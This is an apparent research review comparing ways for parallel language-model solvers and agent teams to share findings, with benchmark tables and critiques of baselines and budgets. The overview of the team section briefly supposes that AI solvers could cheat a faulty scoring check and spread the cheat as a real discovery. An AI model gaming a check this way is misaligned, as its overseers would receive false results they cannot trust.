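Separate solvers waste effort if they keep finding the same things. *Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap with 64 copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on HMMT problems. Every 1,024 tokens, the researchers extracted the facts, intermediate results and failed ideas from each solver's latest reasoning and counted how many were new to the group. As the separate solvers worked longer, more of their findings repeated those of another solver.

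The researchers then tested whether these findings would have been useful to the other solvers. They combined the findings of 64 solvers into one list without duplicates and gave random portions of it to a 4-billion-parameter model at the start of a new attempt. Without the list, the model wrote an average of 26,714 tokens per attempt. With most of the list, it wrote less than half as many tokens and was more accurate. Some of the reduction may come from findings that nearly give away the answer, since the list includes conclusions from solvers that had almost finished.

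Their method, Collaborative Parallel Thinking, builds such a list while the solvers work. Every 2,048 tokens, the model extracts findings from each solver's new reasoning, and the program adds those that aren't too similar to existing entries. Up to 512 entries go into a section of the prompt that all solvers share, while each solver keeps its own chain of thought. The method requires no extra training, so training can't explain any difference from separate solvers.

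Sharing starts only when new findings become scarce. The program averages the number of new entries per step over each group of three steps. It starts sharing when this average falls below 40% of the average for the first three steps, and stops when it falls below 10%. If the solvers first add 50 new entries per step, sharing begins when they add fewer than 20 and ends when they add fewer than 5.

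This delay preserves the variety that debate tends to destroy. With the 4-billion-parameter model, solvers averaged 66.8% accuracy on HMMT 2025 at the usual threshold, 63.4% when sharing began almost immediately, and 59.7% when it began later, at a threshold of 0.3. The usual threshold also did best on HMMT 2024, with 58.4%, compared with 53.1% for almost immediate sharing and 53.9% for the 0.3 threshold. These are averages over many solvers and repeated runs, but each contest has only 30 problems, so a few problems could account for the differences.

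Wang and colleagues matched elapsed time rather than tokens, including the time spent extracting and merging findings. At comparable elapsed times, their method was more accurate than plain parallel sampling, confidence filtering and LeaP, with between 8 and 128 solvers. The comparison is therefore more informative about how long a user has to wait than about token use.

### Attending to another solver's tokens

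Summaries lose detail and take time to write. Some researchers instead connect the solvers inside the model, through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a stored list, called a key, for every token the current one may attend to. A token with key *k* gets a weight proportional to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *q* is the query and *d* is the length of both lists. The model then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of a third set of lists, called values. It stores the keys and values in a cache so that it does not have to reprocess the earlier text.

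In independent sampling, a token can attend only to the question and to earlier tokens from its own solver. Some systems that split one chain of thought into parallel threads also keep the threads separate for most of the work. In *ThreadWeaver* (2025), for example, threads cannot read one another until they finish and return their results to the main chain.

*Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) removes the separation entirely by having solvers share one cache, arranged like a group chat. Each solver can attend to the question, every finished paragraph, the paragraph each peer is still writing, and its own unfinished paragraph. It can use a peer's token almost as soon as the peer produces it.

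The main technical difficulty is that the same paragraph in a shared cache sits at a different distance from each solver. This matters because models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that depends on that position, so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. Recomputing the paragraph's keys for every solver would be slow, so the program leaves the stored keys alone and rotates only the new token's query, which gives the same result.

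The models had not been trained to coordinate. A prompt explained the arrangement, and every thousand tokens the program made one solver check whether its work was redundant. Without this check, solvers often failed to notice that a peer had already solved the problem or found a mistake.

On 817 hard mathematics problems, two connected copies of QwQ-32B reached right answers in fewer steps than one solver. They also did better than two separate solvers whose work, finished or not, the model read before answering. Reading the work this way did better than a vote in this set-up. These comparisons match the number of tokens written one after another, but two solvers write twice as many tokens as one in the same number of steps, so only the comparison with two separate solvers also matches total tokens. On AIME 2025, Rodionov and colleagues compared connected copies of DeepSeek-R1 and of a 235-billion-parameter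 Qwen3 model with a single solver but not with a vote, so the gains there could come from having two attempts.

Sharing the cache adds little time. With about 8,000 tokens in the cache, a step on one graphics processor took 51.7 milliseconds with one solver, 55.3 with two and 60.4 with four. But small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, could not work this way because the other solver's text distracted them.

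### Training the connection

In *LaneRoPE*, Cesa, Hehn and colleagues also found that an untrained connection can lower scores. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 43.6% on four mathematics tests when working alone and 42.1% with the Hogwild! cache. They therefore trained the model to use the connection.

In LaneRoPE, the solvers write in step, and a token can attend to everything that every solver has written up to the same position. Ordinary attention depends on the distance *i* − *j* between two positions. LaneRoPE adds a second rotation for the solver, so attention between token *i* of solver *m* and token *j* of solver *n* also depends on *m* − *n*. The model can then learn to treat a peer's text differently from its own. At the start of training, a strong bias keeps each solver's attention on its own text, and the model learns when to attend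 to other solvers' text.

Training used 2,721 conversations in which a larger model played two assistants solving a problem together. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model with two connected solvers averaged 54.1%. Its accuracy rose from 19.2% to 31.6% on AIME 2024 and from 22.1% to 25.4% on AIME 2025. With majority voting, four connected pairs were also more accurate than eight separate solvers from the original model. Both groups had the same number of solvers and the same length limit, but only the connected pairs had been trained on the conversations.

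The token limit makes this result hard to interpret. The same DeepSeek model scored 51.4% on AIME 2024 in the LeaP study with a limit of 16,384 tokens, so many attempts under the lower limit must have reached it before finishing. The training conversations had fewer than 35 messages per assistant, each with at most 64 tokens, so every solution was under about 2,200 tokens. The model may have learned to finish sooner, which a solver working alone could also learn from the same solutions. Cesa and colleagues did not train separate solvers on short solutions, so the effect of connecting the solvers remains unknown.

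Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LACE*, did include such a baseline. Their method, Lattice Attention, connects four solvers more loosely. A token attends to its own solver's earlier text as usual. In every other layer of the model's second half, an added step lets it also attend to the other solvers' attention results at the same position. Those results already carry information from each solver's earlier text, so the token has access to a digest of its peers' work rather than every word. In simplified form,

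output = own attention + gate × attention across solvers,

where the gate is a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 leaves the solver working alone.

The researchers trained the model on sets of four different solutions to the same problem, each with comments on how it compared with the others. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and variety among the solutions. At the end, the solvers must mark exactly one of the four solutions as the best, and it counts as the answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. LiveBench here is a set of reasoning questions.

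| Training and design | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, separate solvers, vote | 13.3% | 10.0% | 28.0% |
| Four-solution training, separate solvers | 6.7% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Four-solution training, connected solvers | 16.7% | 20.0% | 33.0% |

The connected solvers beat the vote by one problem on AIME 2025 and three on AIME 2024. Li and colleagues report that the connection adds under 1.3% more computation, but their comparisons don't match total tokens or elapsed time. All the scores are very low for this model family. A later version of Qwen3-4B, made for long reasoning, averaged 66.8% on HMMT 2025 in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Lattice Attention was trained on solutions under 3,000 tokens long, so the benefit might not carry over to solvers that can reason at length.

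The middle row is a weaker baseline than it should be, so it only partly supplies the equally trained comparison that other studies lack. Its solvers had to mark exactly one solution as the best without seeing the other three. On LiveBench they did this only 49% of the time, and every failure counted as a wrong answer. A vote among them, which avoids the marking task, scored 15.5%. The connected solvers also had an extra stage of training and up to 11% more parameters. A better control would give separate solvers the same added layers and all the same training, let each layer attend only to its own solver, and choose the answer by vote.

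## Do solvers that use tools gain from sharing what they find?

Teams that share selected findings while they work usually do better than solvers that use the same tools separately. A solver that searches the web or opens a file can learn things that another solver could not work out by reasoning, so its messages can be more useful than those in a debate about mathematics. Most of the gains are a few percentage points, and some nearly disappear when the team is compared with a larger number of separate solvers. Sharing everything, or sharing from the start, sometimes did worse than not sharing.

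### What a tool call adds

A peer's message about a mathematics problem can only save work, but a tool call can bring in information that the question doesn't contain. For example, GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that have web search and other tools, includes one about how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial. A solver can't deduce the number without the trial's record, but once it finds the record, it can pass the number to its peers in a few words. Reports of failed calls are useful too, because peers can then skip sources that don't have the answer.

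*ExComm* (2026) includes a rough test of this difference. Four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite worked on AIME problems with a Python interpreter, and on GAIA questions with web search, file tools and the interpreter. The paper adapted two general methods so that the copies could communicate while working. In debate, the copies repeatedly shared their progress. In mixture-of-agents, a central step merged the four copies' work, and all four continued from the merged version. Every design ended in a majority vote. The table averages results across the two AIME contests and across GAIA's three difficulty levels.

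| Design | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate solvers | 58.8% | 27.2% |
| Four solvers, debate | 58.6% | 29.2% |
| Four solvers, mixture-of-agents | 58.2% | 32.1% |
| Eight separate solvers | 66.0% | 30.6% |

On AIME, neither debate nor mixture-of-agents beat four separate solvers. An interpreter gives every solver the same result for the same code, so one solver's output rarely gives another new information. On GAIA, both methods helped, and mixture-of-agents also beat eight separate solvers, even though merging made the solvers' work almost identical. Mixture-of-agents scored 4.2 on a 0-to-100 scale of how much the solvers' text differed, while debate scored 53.0. The loss of variety that hurts a debate may therefore matter less when the main difficulty is finding a fact. However, the GAIA differences are small and come from a 50-question sample at the two easier levels.

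### Private work before sharing

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BioMedArena*, designed Mutual-Evolve to let solvers share findings while keeping the variety of separate attempts. Four solvers receive the same question and tools but run at temperatures spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. In each round, every solver makes one call to the model, runs any tool calls in the response, and waits for the others.

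For the first ten rounds, no solver can see another's work. This gives the solvers time to go in different directions before an early guess can anchor the group. After that, they may write to a shared workspace, which has four kinds of entry:

- errors, meaning failed approaches and hypotheses that a solver has ruled out
- skills, meaning strategies that others could reuse
- tools, meaning notable tool calls and their results
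- guides, meaning facts, constraints and key evidence

Each solver decides whether to write anything to the workspace. Every third round, the program copies the workspace into each solver's context and labels each entry with its source. A solver must complete at least ten rounds of tool use before settling on an answer. Once all four solvers have finished, each receives the complete workspace, reviews its answer without tools, and confirms or changes it.

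The final vote gives more weight to solvers that contributed more. A solver that wrote *H* entries has a weight of

1 + 0.1*H*.

Suppose two solvers write two entries each and choose one answer, while the other two write six each and choose a different answer. The first answer gets 2.4 votes and the second gets 3.2. The formula is meant to protect a minority that found the right evidence, but it counts entries without checking whether they are true. It also rarely overturns a large majority, because a lone solver would need more than 20 entries to outvote three that wrote nothing.

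Wu and colleagues tested variations of the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5. HLE-Gold is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and BixBench covers computational biology. The standard version here, called "light", runs without extended thinking.

| Design | HLE-Gold | BixBench |
|---|---|---|
| One solver with tools | 32.2% | 34.1% |
| Self-consistency | 35.6% | 35.6% |
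| Mutual-Evolve, standard version | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| No private rounds | 32.9% | 32.2% |
| Five private rounds | 37.6% | 36.1% |
| Fifteen private rounds | 39.6% | 37.6% |
| Reading the workspace every round | 38.3% | 38.0% |
| Two solvers | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| Eight solvers | 36.9% | 40.5% |
| No final confirmation | 37.6% | 38.5% |
| Equal votes | 40.9% | 40.4% |

HLE-Gold has 149 questions, so the 6-point lead over self-consistency amounts to nine questions and could be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how often each design was right where the other was wrong, which would allow a more precise comparison. There is also a lead on BixBench, of about 14 questions out of 205.

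The evidence that the private rounds help is stronger. Without them, the same number of solvers answered about 13 fewer questions correctly on HLE-Gold and 21 fewer on BixBench. The team without private rounds also scored slightly below self-consistency, but only by four questions on HLE-Gold and seven on BixBench. Going from four solvers to eight lowered the score by about seven questions on HLE-Gold and four on BixBench. This is weak evidence that larger teams are worse, but it does suggest that doubling the team brought no large benefit. One possible reason is that eight solvers fill the workspace faster, so each has more to read.

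It is also unclear whether the comparison with self-consistency was fair, because Wu and colleagues don't report how many attempts self-consistency had or how many tokens either design used. If it had fewer than four attempts, some of Mutual-Evolve's lead could come from having more solvers. Mutual-Evolve also required ten rounds of tool use and gave each solver a final review, both of which might help a solver working alone. The toolkit logs the tokens in every call, so someone could check the budgets.

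Scores also depended heavily on how the program shortened long histories. Adding a rule that cut old text from the context lowered Mutual-Evolve's HLE-Gold score to 34.9%, a drop larger than its lead over self-consistency. The researchers chose their standard method for handling histories based on results from these same two tests. They also used it for self-consistency, but did not look for the method that suited self-consistency best.

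### Correcting beliefs that conflict

ExComm sends solvers corrections instead of a record of everyone's findings. Each solver keeps a plan and a list of claims it treats as true. After every step of the plan, a separate module checks the lists for claims that cannot all be true. Suppose two solvers need the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8, and one has 96 while the other stopped at 72. The module checks both numbers with the interpreter and reports 96, with the reasons, to those two solvers only.

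The method depends on mistakes causing disagreements. In runs with four separate solvers, 71.5% of the errors on AIME and 67.0% on GAIA conflicted with something another solver had concluded. Language models identified these conflicts with the help of reference solutions. The other solver could also be wrong, so a conflict shows where to check but not which solver is right.

The module can make mistakes too, so the program adds each correction to the solver's list without deleting the original belief. On one GAIA question, the module confused two units and wrongly corrected a valid calculation. The solvers still had their own working, noticed the error and answered correctly.

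A second module reads the plans and, if two solvers are about to try the same approach, instructs one of them to switch to another. The table shows the results as the researchers added each part.

| Design, four solvers | AIME 2024 | GAIA level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate solvers | 65.3% | 9.0% |
| Corrections that replace beliefs | 68.3% | 8.0% |
| Corrections added beside beliefs | 71.4% | 9.3% |
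| Also steering solvers apart | 72.5% | 14.8% |

Corrections account for most of the gain on AIME but almost none of it on the hardest GAIA questions. The benefit on those GAIA questions came from telling solvers to do different things. This requires a controller that can see all the plans, but solvers don't need to share any findings.

ExComm's four solvers averaged 66.5% across the AIME tests and 32.6% across the GAIA tests, well above the 58.8% and 27.2% of four separate solvers, but ExComm's two modules also use computation. Against eight separate solvers, its lead shrinks to half a point on AIME and two points on GAIA. *ExComm* reports lower API charges than for the eight solvers but a longer median time per problem, 10.5 minutes compared with 7.9. ExComm therefore seems to be a cheaper way to reach about the same accuracy. With eight solvers in both designs, it led by 5.8 points on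 average, at additional cost.

### Keeping a shared memory

Separate solvers often waste time repeating each other's searches, downloads and code. In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tried to save that time by giving the solvers a shared memory. Their system, LTS, runs three teams on the same task. Each team has a lead model that assigns steps to workers with tools, so each team counts as one solver here.

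After each step, a model writes a summary of 15 to 20 words, and a controller with 0.6 billion parameters decides whether to store the summary and the full output in a shared memory. Every lead model receives the list of stored summaries and can open any of the full outputs. In one run, the memory showed that another team had already downloaded a World Bank data file, so a lead model went straight to processing it.

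The researchers trained the controller with reinforcement learning on 33 tasks from AssistantBench, a set of realistic web errands such as finding nearby gyms with early classes. They rewarded correct final answers, gave extra credit for stored entries that a team later opened in a successful run, and penalised storing too much. The table shows results with GPT-5.1.

| What the memory stores | Share of steps stored | AssistantBench | Average time | GAIA |
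|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 24.0% | 1,389 seconds | 47.9% |
| Everything | 100% | 23.0% | 784 seconds | 44.2% |
| Steps that a prompted model approves | 44.4% | 25.7% | 856 seconds | 45.8% |
| Steps that the trained controller approves | 84.9% | 26.7% | 882 seconds | 49.1% |

Sharing saves time more clearly than it improves accuracy. On AssistantBench, the average task took 37% less time with the trained controller than with no memory. The paper reports 44.6%, which does not match its own times. On GAIA, using the controller led to two more correct answers out of 165 than using separate teams. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose more, from 24.8% to 30.4%.

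Storing everything lowered accuracy. The trained controller rejected only about 15% of steps, yet it got eight more GAIA questions right than the memory with no filter. The prompted model rejected more than half and did worse than the trained controller, so choosing the right steps to leave out seems to matter more than keeping the memory small.

Fioresi and colleagues did not report total tokens, but adding more separate teams did not close the gap with LTS. On GAIA, two LTS teams scored 28.5%, while five separate teams scored 25.4% and ten scored 22.4%. A model chose the final answer from the teams' answers, and choosing correctly may have become harder with more teams.

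LTS and Mutual-Evolve treat failures differently. In the World Bank run, the code to read the file crashed, and the LTS controller discarded the step as noise, even though another team loading the file the same way would have hit the same error. Mutual-Evolve has a type of entry for this kind of failure.

*AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name for long research tasks. In one run, a solver found the right answer with help from a peer's unsuccessful search. The task was to find when a certain nineteenth-century shop in Shanghai was founded. One of three solvers read notes in which a peer had listed six shops, explained why most of them didn't fit, and suggested looking for one that sold foreign cloth. The solver checked and rejected the peer's best remaining candidate, then followed the suggestion to a document that gave the right year, 1853. The other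 two solvers ended with 1885 and 1848.

When a solver's context in AgentFugue reaches 64,000 tokens, a trained 9-billion-parameter model called the hub summarises that stretch of work in a note. The note replaces the original text in the solver's context, but the hub keeps the original. A peer that sees a promising note can request the full text and specify what information it needs, and the hub writes an answer to that request.

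AgentFugue, using two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 71.2% on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. One copy alone scored 56.2%, and a system in which a planner divided the work between two subagents scored 59.0%. But the main comparison doesn't include two solvers that each attempted the whole task without communicating, so it can't show how much of the gain came from communication. The budgets also differed slightly, with up to 300 rounds in total for the two AgentFugue solvers and 250 for the planner and its two subagents.

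Summarising old work also frees space in a solver's context, which could help even a solver working alone. In a smaller test with two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accuracy was 58% when the hub's context budget was 32,000 tokens and 36% when it was 128,000. A single ordinary copy had also scored 36% in the main test. Much of AgentFugue's benefit may therefore come from how it handles long histories.

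Notes can also mislead. On another BrowseComp question, a site had to meet eight conditions. The notes listed several that the leading candidate failed, but they also included the repeated claim that it was the only confirmed match for one unusual clue. A solver reread the notes, explained away the failed conditions, and gave the wrong answer with 65% confidence. Hu and colleagues present this as a danger of shared memory, but the solver appears to have reread its own notes, so a solver working alone could make the same mistake.

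### Asking one peer a specific question

Whoever writes a summary has to guess which details others will need. *Ask on Demand* (2026) instead lets a solver request the information it needs. The solver states what it needs, what it already knows, and what decision depends on the answer. A small model called the gate reads the request and the solver's recent context, then approves or denies the request.

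If the gate approves the request, a keyword search of the other solvers' completed steps selects the peer with the best-matching passage. A copy of the model then writes a short answer from that peer's records, including the exact excerpts, while the peer keeps working. If the gate denies the request, the solver continues alone and may ask again later.

To train the gate, the researchers needed to know which requests were worth approving. They recorded full team runs, chose some of the requests, and restored the whole team to its state just before each one. They then ran the team to the end in 5 to 20 pairs of runs, approving the request in one run of each pair and denying it in the other. Later requests had an even chance of approval in both runs. The average difference in final team score between the paired runs estimates how much the answer was worth.

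The training label is "approve" if the average score was higher with the answer, or if the scores were equal and the answer saved tokens. Otherwise it is "deny". If a team succeeds in 12 of 20 continuations with the answer and 11 of 20 without it, the label is "approve", although chance could easily produce that difference. To limit the effect of such labels, the researchers gave less weight to requests whose results varied more. At test time, the gate decides without running any continuations.

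The table gives the share of tasks that three solvers completed. The test used 120 chores from AppWorld and 200 shopping requests from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The team submitted the result of its most confident solver.

| Design | AppWorld, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebShop, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | AppWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | WebShop, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate solvers | 53.9% | 42.5% | 27.5% | 27.2% |
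| Memory adapted from LTS | 54.4% | 43.5% | 31.4% | 28.3% |
| Hub adapted from AgentFugue | 59.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% | 31.8% |
| Ask on Demand | 62.8% | 45.5% | 31.1% | 32.3% |

Ask on Demand beat separate solvers in every comparison. With the larger model, it completed about 11 more AppWorld chores and six more WebShop requests. It used 9% more tokens than separate solvers on AppWorld and 8% fewer on WebShop. These counts include the tokens that every model read, so they reflect the compute used more fully than the figures in most of the other studies.

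The gate accounted for much of the difference on AppWorld. With the larger model, approving every request gave 56.7%, and an untrained gate gave 57.5%. When the program picked a peer at random, WebShop success fell to 40.5%, below that of separate solvers.

The comparison with LTS and AgentFugue is less fair, because the researchers trained their own gate on each benchmark but used untrained versions of the other two methods. With an untrained gate, Ask on Demand scored below the untrained AgentFugue hub's 59.7% on AppWorld. The hub also used fewer tokens than Ask on Demand in three of the four settings, at least partly because it shortened the solvers' histories.

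The researchers also ran larger teams of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each cell below gives the share of AppWorld chores completed, with millions of tokens per chore in brackets. The last two columns give the share that at least one solver completed, called best@k for separate solvers and team@k for communicating ones.

| Solvers | Separate | Ask on Demand | Best@k | Team@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.2% (1.7) | 57.5% (1.9) | 69.2% | 79.2% |
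| 7 | 52.5% (2.4) | 64.2% (2.6) | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| 9 | 55.8% (3.1) | 62.5% (3.2) | 88.3% | 89.2% |

Seven communicating solvers completed 10 more chores than nine separate ones and used fewer tokens. This is the best evidence in these studies that sharing can beat a larger number of separate attempts on tasks with tools. On WebShop, however, nine communicating solvers succeeded slightly less often than nine separate ones (44.5% against 46.0%).

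With nine solvers on AppWorld, communicating teams had only one more chore that at least one solver completed than teams of separate solvers did. Communication raised the share of chores that the team completed mainly because the most confident solver was more often a successful one. A better way to choose among separate results could therefore help more than communication. Even with three solvers, perfect selection among separate results would have given 67.2%, compared with Ask on Demand's actual 62.8%.

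### Who decides what to share, when and with whom

The designs differ in how they try to keep useful findings apart from clutter.

| Method | Who decides what to share | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Evolve | The solver that made the finding | After ten private rounds | All solvers, every third round |
| ExComm | A central module that compares beliefs | After every step | Only the solvers in conflict |
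| LTS | A trained controller | After every step | Teams that open the entry |
| AgentFugue | The hub, then the solver that requests more | When a context reaches 64,000 tokens | Solvers that consult the hub |
| Ask on Demand | The solver that needs help, if the gate agrees | During the task, at the moment of need | Only the solver that asked |

A solver that makes a discovery doesn't know which others will need it, and they can't ask about it if they have no reason to suspect it exists. Ask on Demand would miss a useful but unexpected finding unless some solver happened to ask a related question. ExComm can catch a mistake that neither of two solvers suspects, but only if their claims differ.

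The best time for solvers to share may depend on what they share. Mutual-Evolve did much worse without its private rounds, but solvers in LTS and ExComm share from the first step and beat separate solvers. LTS mostly passes on what tools returned, and ExComm checks a disputed claim before sending a correction. Mutual-Evolve lets solvers write down their own conclusions, which are more likely to be wrong early on. That would explain why Mutual-Evolve needs private rounds first, but none of these studies varied the timing and the content of messages separately.

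## When does a communicating team beat many separate attempts?

A communicating team beats the best of an equal number of separate attempts when its solvers can check partial progress and have enough time to build on it. Park and colleagues found large gains on puzzle games, a packing problem and a compression problem, but none on command-line tasks, where solvers often had no reliable score while they worked. A larger study by another group found that teams usually win on tasks with a score, and that several small teams do better than one big one. If the check is faulty, a solution that cheats it can spread through the team as a real discovery would.

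### How the teams worked

All the solvers in a team had the same instructions, and none was in charge. To choose different approaches, they competed to create numbered folders in the shared directory. The file system let only one solver create each folder, and that solver wrote its planned approach there. A solver that found its approach already in a lower-numbered folder had to choose another.

Each solver then had to log every attempt with its score, as well as any evidence against the leading idea. It could adopt a peer's approach if that approach had a clearly better result, its own approach was blocked, or time was running out. Even then, it had to keep one real difference from the peer's approach. After three attempts without improvement, it had to switch to a different kind of approach.

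These rules guard against the loss of variety that weakens debate. But solvers working alone did not receive them, which makes it harder to tell how much communication itself helped. An instruction to log every attempt and switch approaches after three failures might help a lone solver too.

### Four games out of 25

Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. On each game, they ran it 64 times alone, in 20 teams of three and in 20 teams of five. Each solver could take up to five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. Teams of three solved 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate solvers. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five.

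All the successes by teams of five and by lone solvers came from four games. The table's last column applies the best@*k* formula to the solo results with *k* = 33, because 33 lone solvers match a team of five on average.

| Game | Solo successes in 64 runs | Best of 5 | Team of 5 | Best of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 100% | 99% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8% | 20% | 52% |
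| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 15% | 52% |
| The other 21 games | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all 25 | | 2.2% | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The team of five and the 33 separate solvers reach the same average by doing well on different games. The separate solvers would do much better on AR25 and SB26, while only the teams solved LP85. The figure of 33 is also uncertain, because it depends on a single solo success on each of AR25 and SB26. About 21 solvers would have matched the team if there had been two solo successes on each of those games, and no number would have matched it if there had been none.

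The results on FT09 and LP85 are much more reliable. Even teams of three solved FT09 in 90% of trials, compared with 25.9% for the best of three separate attempts. On LP85, 13 of 20 teams of five succeeded, while all 64 lone solvers failed.

Teams also tended to get further in games they didn't finish. On average, a team of five reached a higher level than the best of five separate attempts on 18 games and a lower level on seven. The largest gain was 4.3 levels, on LP85, and the largest loss was 0.85. The teams' lead grew towards the end of a game. They came within five levels of finishing 1.2 times as often as the best of five, and finished 3.6 times as often. One would expect this pattern if solvers pass on what they learn at each level.

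Each solver played its own copy of the game, so one solver's success did not clear the level for the others, but it could show them how. This improved the average team member as well as the best one. On the benchmark's efficiency score, which compares a solver's actions with a human player's, a lone solver averaged 3.8%, the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, and the best of five separate solvers scored 8.8%.

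The teams may also have benefited from pauses that lone solvers didn't have. A member that got ahead had to stop taking game actions until the slowest member caught up, and it could inspect the game and exchange notes while it waited.

The teams still have an advantage when compared by tokens written. Park and colleagues calculate that 33 separate solvers would write 4.9 times as many tokens as a team of five. Since each team member wrote nearly twice as much as a lone solver, the ratio should be closer to 3.5. Neither figure includes the tokens team members read from the shared log, so the true advantage could be smaller.

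### Teams with too little budget

In the first test of the budget, run on LP85 and SB26, a lone solver received as many actions as a whole team of five. On LP85, the lone solver cleared no level in more than 10% of trials, while the team finished the game in 65%. On SB26, the lone solver never finished, compared with 15% for the team and about 8% for the best of five. Giving one solver more actions did not match the team's results on these two games, but the researchers chose them because teams had done well on them.

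In the second test, each team member received a fifth of the normal actions, so the whole team had the budget of one ordinary solver. This time the team did worse than a lone solver with the same total, and cleared no level beyond the first in LP85 or the third in SB26. Each member had only about as many actions as the human baseline, which left little room to learn the rules by trial and error.

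Even with a full budget, teams trailed separate solvers across the 25 games until each solver had written about 400,000 tokens. Park and colleagues call this early loss a coordination tax, but they did not measure its causes. One possible cause is that reading and writing logs takes time. Another is that a solver that has to avoid its peers' approaches may have to start with a worse one.

### How one discovery moved through a team

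Polyominoes are shapes made of squares joined edge to edge, like the pieces in Tetris. In a task from the Frontier-CS benchmark, solvers write a program that packs between 100 and 10,000 of them into as small a rectangle as possible. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases, and solvers can submit programs as often as they like. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set the previous record of 0.894 in *CORAL*, using four solvers that shared a memory.

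| Model and time limit | Separate runs | Best separate score | Teams | Best team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 60 | 0.883 | 20 teams of three | 0.945 |
| Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 12 | 0.893 | 2 teams of four | 0.922 |
| Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 12 | 0.891 | 2 teams of four | 0.910 |

The three-hour comparison is well matched, with 60 solvers on each side. In the long runs, the separate solvers outnumbered those in teams 12 to eight. But two teams are too few to show how often a team would win, and the researchers report only the best run of each kind. The best Sonnet team scored higher in three hours than either Sonnet team did in the longer test, which suggests that a record depends heavily on the number of tries.

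In the record run, the first solver packed pieces in rows and then along the top edge of the filled area, while the second placed each piece as low as it would go. Both methods left enclosed gaps, and the score stalled near 0.80. The first solver then proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most filled squares. Its program was slow, and for about half an hour the idea hardly raised the score.

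The second solver rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the first solver's code, and made it faster. The score rose to nearly 0.87. The solver then found a way to try every rotation and reflection of a piece within the two-second limit per case, which raised the score above 0.90. The third solver added a bonus for touching the walls of the rectangle, and further refinements raised the score to 0.945.

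Communication let one solver pass a weak first version of the idea to a second solver that could make it work. The strongest lone solver also tried maximising contact but didn't get as far in three hours, and other teams considered searching all the orientations but struggled with the time limit.

### Joining two lines of work

The compression task used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Solvers had to build the smallest program they could, counting its code, that classifies at least 99.4% of the test images correctly. One team of four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 96 hours, as did four separate copies. The team's smallest program was 1,957 bytes, and the smallest from the separate solvers was 3,160 bytes.

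For about the first half hour, the team's best program stayed near 75,000 bytes, while the separate solvers had already got below 15,000. Then the team's first solver tried a network that applies the same small set of filters nine times instead of storing nine sets. Once this produced a working program of 5,329 bytes, the other three solvers adopted it within ten minutes and began to improve different parts.

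The third solver shrank the final layer, which turns image features into a score for each digit, and let a few features bypass the smaller layer to recover the lost accuracy. The second solver restricted many of the layer's stored numbers to five whole-number values, which compress well. The first solver had found a saving elsewhere in the network, but its program was 1,993 bytes when the team's best was already 1,970. It combined its saving with the second solver's layer and reached 1,959 bytes. The second solver then saved two more bytes by reordering the stored values.

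Keeping only the best of four programs would have discarded the 1,993-byte program, even though it contained part of the winning design. This is the clearest case of a team doing something that separate attempts could not, but it is a single trial, so it can't show how often this would happen.

Park and colleagues also beat what they call the best-known human solution, which is 2,461 bytes long. That program is their own compressed version of a small open-source model, so it doesn't show how small a person could make the classifier if size were the goal.

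### Why a score lets progress accumulate

The researchers explain these gains by "verified progress sharing": once a score confirms an improvement, every solver can continue from it. Suppose a task needs *m* improvements in a row, and let *X*ᵢⱼ be the time that solver *i* would take to find improvement *j*. The fastest of *k* separate solvers finishes in

*T*(best) = minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ,

while a team that shares each improvement at once finishes in

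*T*(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose solver A needs one hour to find the first improvement and nine more to find the second, while solver B needs eight hours and then two. Working separately, each takes ten hours. If they share improvements, A finds the first after one hour and B finds the second two hours later, so the team takes three hours.

A communicating team's advantage grows with the number of improvements a task needs. Suppose a task needs ten improvements, and a solver finds each one at a random time, after an hour on average. One solver takes ten hours on average, and a team of five that shares each improvement takes two. Within four hours, the team finishes 99.5% of the time, while at least one of five separate solvers finishes only 4% of the time.

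With a single step, the two formulas give the same time, so communication doesn't help. Communication also helps less when solvers duplicate one another's searches. If the five solvers pursue only two distinct lines of search, the team's average time rises from two hours to five.

This is an illustration rather than a measurement. In the model, solvers can pass on improvements instantly and with no overhead, so a team can never be slower than separate solvers. The model therefore leaves out the start-up overhead seen in the experiments, where teams lost when budgets were small.

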